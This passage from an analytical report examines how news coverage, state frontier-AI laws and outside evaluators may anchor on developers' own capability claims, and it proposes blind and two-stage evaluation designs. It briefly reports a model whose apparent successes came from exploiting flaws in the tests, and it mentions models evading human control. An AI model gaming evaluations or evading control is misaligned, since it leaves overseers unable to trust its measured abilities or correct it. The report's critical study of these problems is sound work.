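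SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) attributed the number to OpenAI: "OpenAI says that o3 solved 25.2%" of the problems. Quartz attributed the record to OpenAI but gave no number. heise online's *OpenAI's new o3 model aims to outperform humans in reasoning benchmarks* and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reported that OpenAI had presented the results, but stated the score itself as fact.

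In two other stories, readers couldn't tell who had run the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet* said that o3 "achieved a 25.2 percent success rate". *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), a TIME article about the difficulty of evaluating AI, used almost the same words. TIME published it four days after the announcement, so launch-day pressure is a weaker excuse there. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (Goldman, 2024) didn't mention FrontierMath.

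Five of the seven stories gave the number, and none of them mentioned the "aggressive" computing settings that OpenAI had described in the livestream.

TIME and The Decoder included an outside reaction. TIME quoted the director of Epoch AI, which built the FrontierMath benchmark, calling the result "far better than our team expected so soon after release". Readers could easily take this to mean that the score had been checked, but Epoch AI didn't publish its own result until April. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI later explained that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and that it had asked before announcing FrontierMath in November but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

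Two of the seven outlets covered the subject again in January because of the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch AI now thought it should have been more open. Fortune's *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that only a verbal agreement kept it from training on them. The headline quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus. Meyer warned readers to scrutinise OpenAI's claims but still wrote that o3 had "scored a shade over 25%", without mentioning the condition about computing power.

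Three stories about Epoch AI's result of about 10% in April 2025 all presented the 25% score as OpenAI's claim, but they drew different lessons from the gap. BusinessGhana told readers not to take benchmarks at face value, "particularly when the source is a company with services to sell". Crouse thought the gap wasn't necessarily a reason to distrust benchmarks and advised readers to check the version numbers.

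These twelve stories aren't enough to conclude that reporters became more careful between December and April, because the stories aren't a random sample and the three from April came from outlets that weren't among the December seven. Reporters also attribute numbers more readily when there are two, because they have to explain which belongs to whom.

### Larger studies of news and its sources

For *An Industry-Led Debate?*, a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This is good evidence that companies had a large influence on what AI news covered. But the study predates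 ChatGPT, and counting sources doesn't show whether reporters believed them.

Health news provides much better evidence on how claims pass from a source into a story. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 related news stories. It counted any claim that went further than the scientific paper as an exaggeration.

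| Type of exaggeration | News stories with it when the press release had it | News stories with it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so press officers and reporters may have independently exaggerated some papers in the same way. To test for cause and effect, many of the same researchers ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019), with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, such as "may" instead of "causes" for a correlation, an explicit caveat about causation for others, and both or neither for the rest. They then checked 2,257 news stories.

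Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories from press releases randomly assigned the suggested wording, and in 52% of stories from the rest. This comparison understates the effect of the wording, because press offices could reject the suggestions and often wrote cautious releases without them. When the researchers instead grouped releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% for cautious releases and 32% for the others. That gap is much larger, but this comparison is not randomised, and cautious press offices may also choose different research to publicise. Cautious releases got about as much coverage as the others.

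Together these studies make it likely that reporters copy much of their sources' wording, whether it is exaggerated or careful. They may copy more or less from AI launch announcements than from university press releases. A health reporter can usually read the scientific paper, while someone covering an AI launch may have only the developer's post and system card. But reporters may be more suspicious of a company with a product to sell than of a university.

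### Whether this is anchoring

None of the studies above measures anchoring in the strict sense. A reporter who copies the word "causes" from a press release may have no opinion of their own that the release could distort. The trial recorded only what appeared in print and did not measure what reporters believed or how they judged the next piece of evidence.

The April 2025 coverage of o3 comes closer to anchoring, because reporters were judging a new result with an old claim in mind. Gülen's headline was "OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says 'try 10'". A score of 10% would have been about five times the previous best in December, but by April it was a disappointment, partly because people had already heard 25%, though newer OpenAI models had also overtaken o3 by then. The developer's figure gave reporters their point of comparison. But anchoring would have pulled their view of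 the model up toward 25%, and in these stories it moved down. The gap between the two numbers was also the news being reported, so reporters would have compared them anyway.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about the same benchmark, describes a stronger reaction among researchers. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad because of its 25% score. The smaller o3-mini later scored 32% on FrontierMath with a programming tool, but came nowhere close to crushing the Olympiad. The post concludes that "we over-updated". This is one anecdote, and it shows people reading too much into a score, which can happen even when they have no later result to judge.

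An experiment with working reporters could test for anchoring directly. All of them would read about Epoch AI's 10% result and estimate o3's score on a new set of problems, but only half would first see OpenAI's 25%. That half could reasonably give somewhat higher estimates, because the 25% shows what a version of the model could do with more computing power. To rule out that explanation, the researchers could tell everyone that the new test would use the public version of o3 at the settings Epoch AI used. If the reporters who had seen the 25% still gave clearly higher estimates, anchoring would be the most likely explanation. No study of this kind appears to exist for AI news.

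## Do lawmakers and officials rely on thresholds that developers set?

Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have let AI developers decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. The states decided only which companies their laws cover and what counts as a catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach but requires more outside testing. Legislators chose to rely on developers knowingly, so this reliance is not anchoring. Anchoring could still affect how officials judge new evidence about a model.

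### What legislators decided themselves

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

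These triggers measure size rather than danger, but a company can usually use them to work out whether a law covers it before it trains a model. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. The review does not cover the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks.

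The three states also define a catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers the harm legislators want to prevent but doesn't specify what test result should make a company worry about it.

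### Who sets the capability thresholds, and who checks them

California relies on large developers to set thresholds, test their own models and decide whether the models have crossed them. The state's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires each large developer to publish a framework that covers "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The developer must also publish a summary of its assessment results and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any.

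California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A developer that sets a threshold too high in its framework and then sticks to it hasn't broken that rule. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect many judgements that turn out to be too optimistic.

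New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The clause on thresholds in its amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) is almost identical to California's. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may require more reporting. That could give officials more evidence, but the act does not expressly let the office set capability thresholds.

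Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audits with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write themselves.

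The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version from before the bill was signed, provides for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but none of these duties requires the auditor to test a model.

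Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give a model a biology test and to add safeguards if the model scores higher than the median human expert. An auditor could check that the developer ran the test and acted on the score. The auditor would not have to decide whether the expert median is the right threshold, or whether better elicitation would have produced a higher score.

However, two other provisions suggest a broader audit. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is in the same section of the bill, so an auditor may need to consider whether a developer had reasonable grounds for placing a model below a threshold. Another clause lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". The first auditors may therefore have some choice about how closely to examine a capability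 judgement.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has companies define their own "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable, refer to model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance. They therefore can't relax the standard when a model they want to release turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

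Companies that sign the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as running their own tests. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report with all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. This gives officials some raw evidence as well as the developer's conclusion.

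A company can skip the outside evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For the second exemption, the company must show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than the earlier one on some quick benchmarks. No outsider has to run those benchmarks, so a self-reported score can help exempt a model from the outside tests that might have contradicted it.

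| Law or code | Who sets the capability thresholds? | Who tests the model against them? | What outside check is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The developer, but they must be measurable | The developer and usually outside evaluators | Outside tests, plus a report to the AI Office |

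A few newer laws give governments a larger role. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot in which up to five expert organisations will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets such organisations earn official recognition but doesn't require developers to use them.

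### How precise the thresholds are

Developers and lawmakers have both tried to describe help with biological weapons, so it is a good test of how clear these thresholds are. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers a model that helps people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers one that replaces rare experts in making new ones. The three state laws refer to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, and the EU code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

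A model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen would have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it would probably lower the barriers to entry in the EU's sense. Whether it gives "expert-level assistance" depends on whether that phrase describes the quality of the advice or the difficulty of the weapon. None of these descriptions specifies a test or a pass mark, so two companies could put similar models on different sides of a threshold without either breaking its own rules.

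Developers' frameworks often use vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

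These are low scores against a demanding standard. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

Companies' written promises about outside testing are also weak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three companies' frameworks. Anthropic's provides for evaluations "internally and by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI's for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's for external evaluations "as appropriate". None of these lines commits the company to letting an outsider repeat the tests behind a threshold judgement. All three companies did more than this wording requires in early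 2026, when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

The wording of companies' frameworks matters more now that states can fine companies for breaking them. It would be hard to prove that a company broke a promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation in California is still legally unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to make only vague promises.

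### The case for letting developers set the thresholds

Developers know their models better than regulators do, and regulators often lack the staff to catch up. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier and work out how they affected the office's work. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. An understaffed regulator that set out to write its own thresholds might still end up borrowing the developers' thresholds.

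Thresholds in a law can also go out of date quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will soon be so easy that evaluators can't use them to tell the most capable models apart. If a legislature had written one of those tests into law, it might have needed to amend the law within a year or two.

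The EU already has this problem with a much simpler number, the AI Act's trigger of 10²⁵ operations. The leaders of the drafting group assumed that the code's safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the trigger might soon cover hundreds of models, many far from the frontier. Amending the act takes much longer than revising a company's framework.

The laws also put some limits on this flexibility. Under all three state laws, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, so this rule addresses an existing problem. But the company doesn't need anyone's approval for the change.

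### The objection that industry wrote the first draft

The companies' frameworks came before the laws. Twelve companies published them after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. California's legislators then made such frameworks compulsory in SB 53, declaring that the major developers had already established them "as an industry best practice". New York's amended law contains almost the same statement.

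New York's act originally required a "safety and security protocol" with protections against "critical harm" and details of testing procedures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act replaced the protocol with a California-style framework. Developers would have written the protocol too, so the amendment did not take the power to set thresholds away from the state. Andrews, reporting for the privacy association IAPP, says the final text reduced developers' obligations after pressure from the technology industry.

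Illinois later used nearly the same clause on thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws together have effectively created a national standard. The EU code also refers to industry practice, defining "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk.

This history supports the objection that an industry's first draft can become the starting point for regulation. If companies had begun with numerical limits on risk, legislators might now be arguing about the right number instead of requiring companies to describe their approach. Kalkar and colleagues warn more generally that oversight without well-designed institutions is vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators.

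But anchoring is only one possible explanation for the similar texts, and probably not the main one. Lobbying can change a law without changing what legislators believe. Copying another state's wording saves work and spares companies from following several sets of rules. Legislators may also have thought that nobody knew enough to write better thresholds.

### How officials reacted to Mythos Preview

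American officials responded to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview before any outside evaluator had published results. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to know the possible risks of Mythos and similar models and to take precautions.

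Citing two unnamed sources, Reuters reported that Bessent and Powell had warned bank CEOs at a meeting about the risks of an Anthropic model (*Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in a television interview. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* says Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of the company's internal testing.

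The officials may have known more than the public. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, and infers that the meeting reflected those talks. It isn't clear whether Bessent and Powell had also seen results from government testers.

Calling the meeting was reasonable even if officials had only Anthropic's word. Warning the banks took little effort, and a successful attack on a large bank could do great damage. An official who thought Anthropic had only a one in five chance of being right could still sensibly have called the banks in. So the meeting shows that officials took the claim seriously, but not that they believed it more than they should have.

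AISI published its results within six days. It had received Mythos Preview early, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm. It had also run the same kinds of test on other models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with them directly. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step corporate attack in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

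Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which was probably the question that mattered most to large banks.

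In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Officials who had treated the April limits as lasting would have had to revise that view within about a month.

The House members' letter to the National Cyber Director that month relied on Anthropic's claim about software flaws, although AISI's first results had been public for weeks. AISI's published tests had not measured how many flaws the model could find in real software, so the members had no outside figure to use instead. The letter is therefore not clear evidence that they anchored on the first claim they heard.

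Anthropic's account made officials more worried. The laws raise the opposite concern, that officials will too easily accept a developer's report that its model is below a threshold. How officials reacted to an alarming claim is a poor guide to how they would treat a reassuring one, since taking a warning too seriously is usually safer than missing a real danger.

### Telling delegation from anchoring

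An official who relies on a developer's threshold may only be following the law. Anchoring would be a separate effect on the official's own judgement, and would be easiest to see when outside evidence conflicts with the developer's conclusion.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold is an example of such a conflict. If a California official read both METR's review and Anthropic's risk report and took no action, the public couldn't tell why from the inaction alone. The official might have given too much weight to Anthropic's verdict and too little to METR's evidence. Or the official might agree with METR but conclude that the state has no case, because Anthropic followed its framework and made its statements reasonably and in good faith.

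Delegation can therefore hide anchoring and make a developer's judgement look better supported than it is. From 2028, an Illinois auditor may report that a company complied with its framework, and the company may report that its model is below a dangerous threshold. If the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own procedure, an official who treats the two reports as independent evidence of the model's safety counts the company's judgement twice.

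## What would make outside evaluations less dependent on developers' claims?

The most direct remedy for anchoring is for evaluators to finish their estimate before they see the developer's figure. If they already know the figure, they can finish checking the run before they look at their own score. The main drawback of working without the developer is weak elicitation, which could lead an evaluator to miss a real danger.

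### Estimating first

Auditors can already do something similar. *AS 2501*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors, lets them develop an "independent expectation" of an uncertain item, either instead of testing the company's process or in addition to it. They can also check the company's estimate against later events.

An evaluator can know the developer's process and assumptions and still form an independent expectation. Auditors have to consider a company's process and main assumptions so that they don't miss relevant factors, and they may use its data and methods after testing them. But estimating first doesn't guarantee independence, because management's preference still influenced auditors who had already made their own estimate. An AI evaluator should therefore leave the first estimate with someone else, so that nobody can quietly revise it.

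Evaluators who test a model before release are in the best position to form their own judgment before seeing the developer's, because the developer hasn't yet published a score. Someone reviewing a risk report could read the evidence, write down a probability and only then read the developer's conclusion. That would take little extra time, but the developer would have to supply its evidence separately from its conclusions.

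### Hiding the evaluator's own result

Physicists often use blind analysis to hide their results from themselves, for example by altering the data (Stanford News, 2015). In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, social psychologist Robert MacCoun and Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method. They had biology, psychology and the social sciences in mind, according to PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*.

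Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* describes an early example. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the exact angle between two parts of the apparatus, so Dunnington asked a machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Without the true angle, Dunnington could not calculate the ratio while he was still making corrections.

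Software could do the same for an AI benchmark by adding a secret number between −15 and +15 percentage points to every score it shows the evaluator. A displayed score of 74% could then mean anything from 59% to 89%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the real score is close to the developer's 80%. The software reveals the real score after the evaluator has fixed the faults and recorded the final settings. This works even if the evaluator already knows the developer's score.

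The evidence that physicists need blind analysis is only circumstantial. Klein and Roodman found that past measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, agreed better with the averages published beforehand than with the modern values. They call the effect "not striking" and note that they selected the four quantities themselves. Errors in shared techniques could also explain it.

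Klein and Roodman say that none of their techniques for blind analysis works when people accept or reject events one at a time by looking at them. This limit matters for AI because evaluators need to read transcripts to find broken tools and cheating, and a reader who sees eight successes in ten transcripts can guess the score. Giving readers equal numbers of successes and failures would hide the score fairly well.

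### Checking the setup without the new model's score

Comparing a result with the developer's score catches real faults in the test setup. An evaluator can catch some of these without that score by testing the harness on an older model whose scores several groups have reproduced, then fixing the harness before running the new model. This won't reveal a fault that affects only the new model, such as a host that cuts off its answers, so the evaluator should also count empty, incomplete and refused replies, and fix the cause whatever the score is.

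Fixing the number of settings in advance prevents the evaluator from stopping at a convenient result. In the earlier example, reasonable settings gave an average of 70 and the developer had reported 80. Stopping on a match raised the average published score to 72.5. An evaluator who committed to five settings and published the average of all five would get 70 on average, whatever the developer had reported. That would take five runs, only about one more than the average when stopping on a match.

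Government institutes already recommend some of these practices. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from a group with ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, calls preregistration best practice. This means agreeing on the experiments before starting work with the model. Evaluators should also record every setting they try and divide the benchmark into three separate parts:

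- two to five questions for first experiments
- about 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- about 20–30% for the final score

Dividing the questions keeps tuning separate from the final score, as AISI already does, but makes the published result less precise. If an evaluator reserved a quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions for the final score, the standard error for a model that scores 80% would double from about 2.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

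The same guide tells evaluators to check that results on the first few questions are broadly consistent with developers' scores or other published results, and to investigate "substantial discrepancies". This again gives mismatches more attention than matches. A check on so few questions can also catch only severe faults. If a bad harness lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the model would still get at least four of five questions right about a third of the time.

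A better rule is to review the same number of randomly chosen transcripts whether or not the score matches. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows why good results need checking too. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning it could complete, at a set success rate, tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

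### Publishing more than one result

Publishing the raw result beside the adjusted one lets readers judge the adjustment and helps them avoid counting the developer's figure twice.

Evaluators should also report a standard run separately from a maximum-effort run. OpenAI recommends different setups for comparing models and for measuring what one model can do. The gap between the two results can be large. When AISI raised the budget in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. It also wants reports to give the cost of each success, since even a low success rate can be dangerous if repeated attempts are cheap.

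OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the most from its models and asks them to include a baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool. This should make them less likely to underestimate a model, but it also gives OpenAI influence over how they measure it. A run that evaluators designed alone would show how much difference OpenAI's advice made.

### Arguing against the developer's figure

Evaluators who have already seen the developer's figure can write down reasons it might be wrong before giving their own judgement. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, nearly all with more than ten years' experience.

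An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel to each expert's workplace and asked whether a small dent was worth repairing. The experimenter suggested that the car was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, then asked for the expert's own estimate. Before estimating, half of the experts heard that a friend thought the suggested price was too high (or too low), and had to give arguments against that price.

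| What the expert did first | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Gave counter-arguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Giving counter-arguments reduced the gap by about two-thirds, but each average comes from only 15 people, and the friend's opinion alone may have influenced the experts. The experts may also have felt freer to disagree with a customer once they heard that a friend already had.

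In a second experiment, the researchers addressed the question of politeness by telling 31 students that the anchors were random. The students estimated the chances of political events, such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next election. Arguments for an event raised their estimates and arguments against it lowered them, but neither significantly changed the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors. This suggests that counter-arguments push an estimate in the opposite direction from the anchor but don't remove the anchor's influence.

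If the developer's figure is correct, an evaluator who lists only reasons that it is too high may therefore produce an estimate that is too low. Listing reasons in both directions seems safer, though neither experiment tested that. The method takes little effort, and it suits threshold and risk judgements better than benchmark scores, which software usually calculates.

### Disclosing how developers ran their tests

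An evaluator who knows exactly how the developer ran a test doesn't have to guess the settings by trying to reproduce the developer's score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about chemical and biological tests in their reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assesses the reports using STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin helped to write.

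At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, but seven others were not met by any report, even partially. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have shown its conclusions were wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Developers wrote them before STREAM existed, and reporting may have improved since.

Missing context can change what a score seems to mean. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its earlier model o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

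Stating in advance what would disprove a conclusion could be especially useful against anchoring. If a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold but says that a score above 50% on a certain test would change that conclusion, an evaluator can run the test instead of judging whether the conclusion sounds reasonable. Developers could also release their methods before their scores, so that evaluators can copy the settings without seeing the scores.

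Evaluation Cards, a reporting system by Reuel and colleagues, labels each result with who produced it and flags disagreements. Where more than one organisation reported the same measure, the results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same however many questions a test has.

The labels could remind readers to be careful with self-reported scores, but no study has tested whether they reduce anchoring. Adding a field that shows whether an outside evaluator had seen the developer's score before finishing the test would let researchers check whether evaluators who had seen the score published results closer to it. Getting people to fill in the field may be hard, since none of the 635 benchmarks in the collection has a link to a preregistered plan.

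### Changing who pays and who can publish

Kalkar and colleagues propose changing the institutions as well as the tests. Independent verification organisations would record a plan before testing, justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. The company could respond to the final findings but not suppress them, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

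Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies be required to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. They want to avoid what happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. Part of the fund would pay for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

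This plan would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but it would require new laws and several institutions that don't exist yet. There are also few qualified evaluators, and many of them are AI company staff or contractors. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get only a structured summary. Evaluators would also receive the developer's own test results, so the plan would prevent anchoring only if they got those results after finishing their first run.

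Evaluators need to be able to run a test, as well as have the right to publish the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that independent evaluators need freedom from undue influence, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test but did not control its computing, funding or model access had partial independence at most. This follows partly from how the paper defines independence, but it is also a practical problem, because a team that can't rerun a test has to rely on someone else's result.

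### Testing blind first and consulting second

The developer often knows how to get better performance from its model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts. An evaluator who did not know this could underestimate how dangerous the model is.

Physicists have also been misled by earlier results. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay. The team had concentrated on reducing background noise because an earlier experiment had set a limit suggesting that any signal would be tiny. After hearing that another laboratory had found a signal about a hundred times larger than that limit, the physicist changed a setting and saw the signal immediately.

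An evaluator can get the benefit of the developer's help and still produce an independent estimate by working in two stages:

1. The evaluator records a plan and runs the test without the developer's score or advice, then deposits the result, settings and logs with a third party.
2. The developer reviews the setup and suggests changes. The evaluator tries them, keeps a separate set of tasks for the final score, and records the effect of each change.

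The evaluator then publishes both results. Suppose the blind run gives 58%. The developer points out that the host is cutting off answers, and fixing this raises the score to 66%. Adding a memory feature that the developer recommends raises it to 77%, close to the developer's 80%. Readers can see that eight points came from correcting a fault and 11 from the memory feature. If the evaluator had published only the 77%, it would have looked like independent confirmation of the developer's score.

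For a dangerous ability, officials should plan around the 77%, because a capable attacker might find the same feature. The 58% measures what the evaluator could find alone. Anchoring could still affect the second result, but readers would know how far it had moved and why.

The same method would work for risk conclusions. A reviewer could estimate a probability before reading the developer's conclusion, estimate it again afterward, and publish both. If METR had done this in October, outsiders would have better evidence about whether Anthropic's use of the word "low" influenced METR's own verdict.

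Two stages take longer than one, and some evaluators get less than a week before a release. They could do the blind run on a random quarter of the tasks, though the first result would be less precise. Developers may also give poor advice if a high score would bring stricter safeguards, so the model might be able to do better than the second result shows. No published trial has tested the design with AI evaluators, but the earlier research on people who judged before taking advice supports it.

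### An experiment that would measure anchoring

Researchers could measure the effect by giving working evaluators the same transcripts and changing only the figure the developer claims. Each evaluator would read 40 transcripts of an unnamed model attempting long tasks, without being told which attempts succeeded. They would then estimate what percentage of a larger set of similar tasks the model could complete, which the researchers would already know from running the whole set.

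A control group would make estimates without seeing a developer's figure. If the group's median estimate were 50%, with the 15th and 85th percentiles at 40% and 60%, the researchers would use those two percentiles as the low and high figures, following Jacowitz and Kahneman's method. They would then randomly assign new evaluators to read that the model had completed either four or six of ten other tasks in the developer's tests.

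If the median estimates in these groups were 45% and 55%, the anchoring index would be:

(55 − 45) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

Some of that movement would be reasonable, because a test on ten tasks is evidence. For a model that succeeds half the time, the score on such a test has a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the control group's estimates typically missed the true answer by 10 points, the earlier precision formula would give the developer's figure a weight of about 0.29, and only the remaining 0.21 would suggest anchoring.

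The main difficulty would be finding enough evaluators. If estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 10 points, the researchers would need about 85 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of that size. Adding a control group of the same size would bring the total to about 250 people, several times METR's staff. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several models, seeing a high figure, a low figure or no figure for each, but participants might then guess the purpose of the study.

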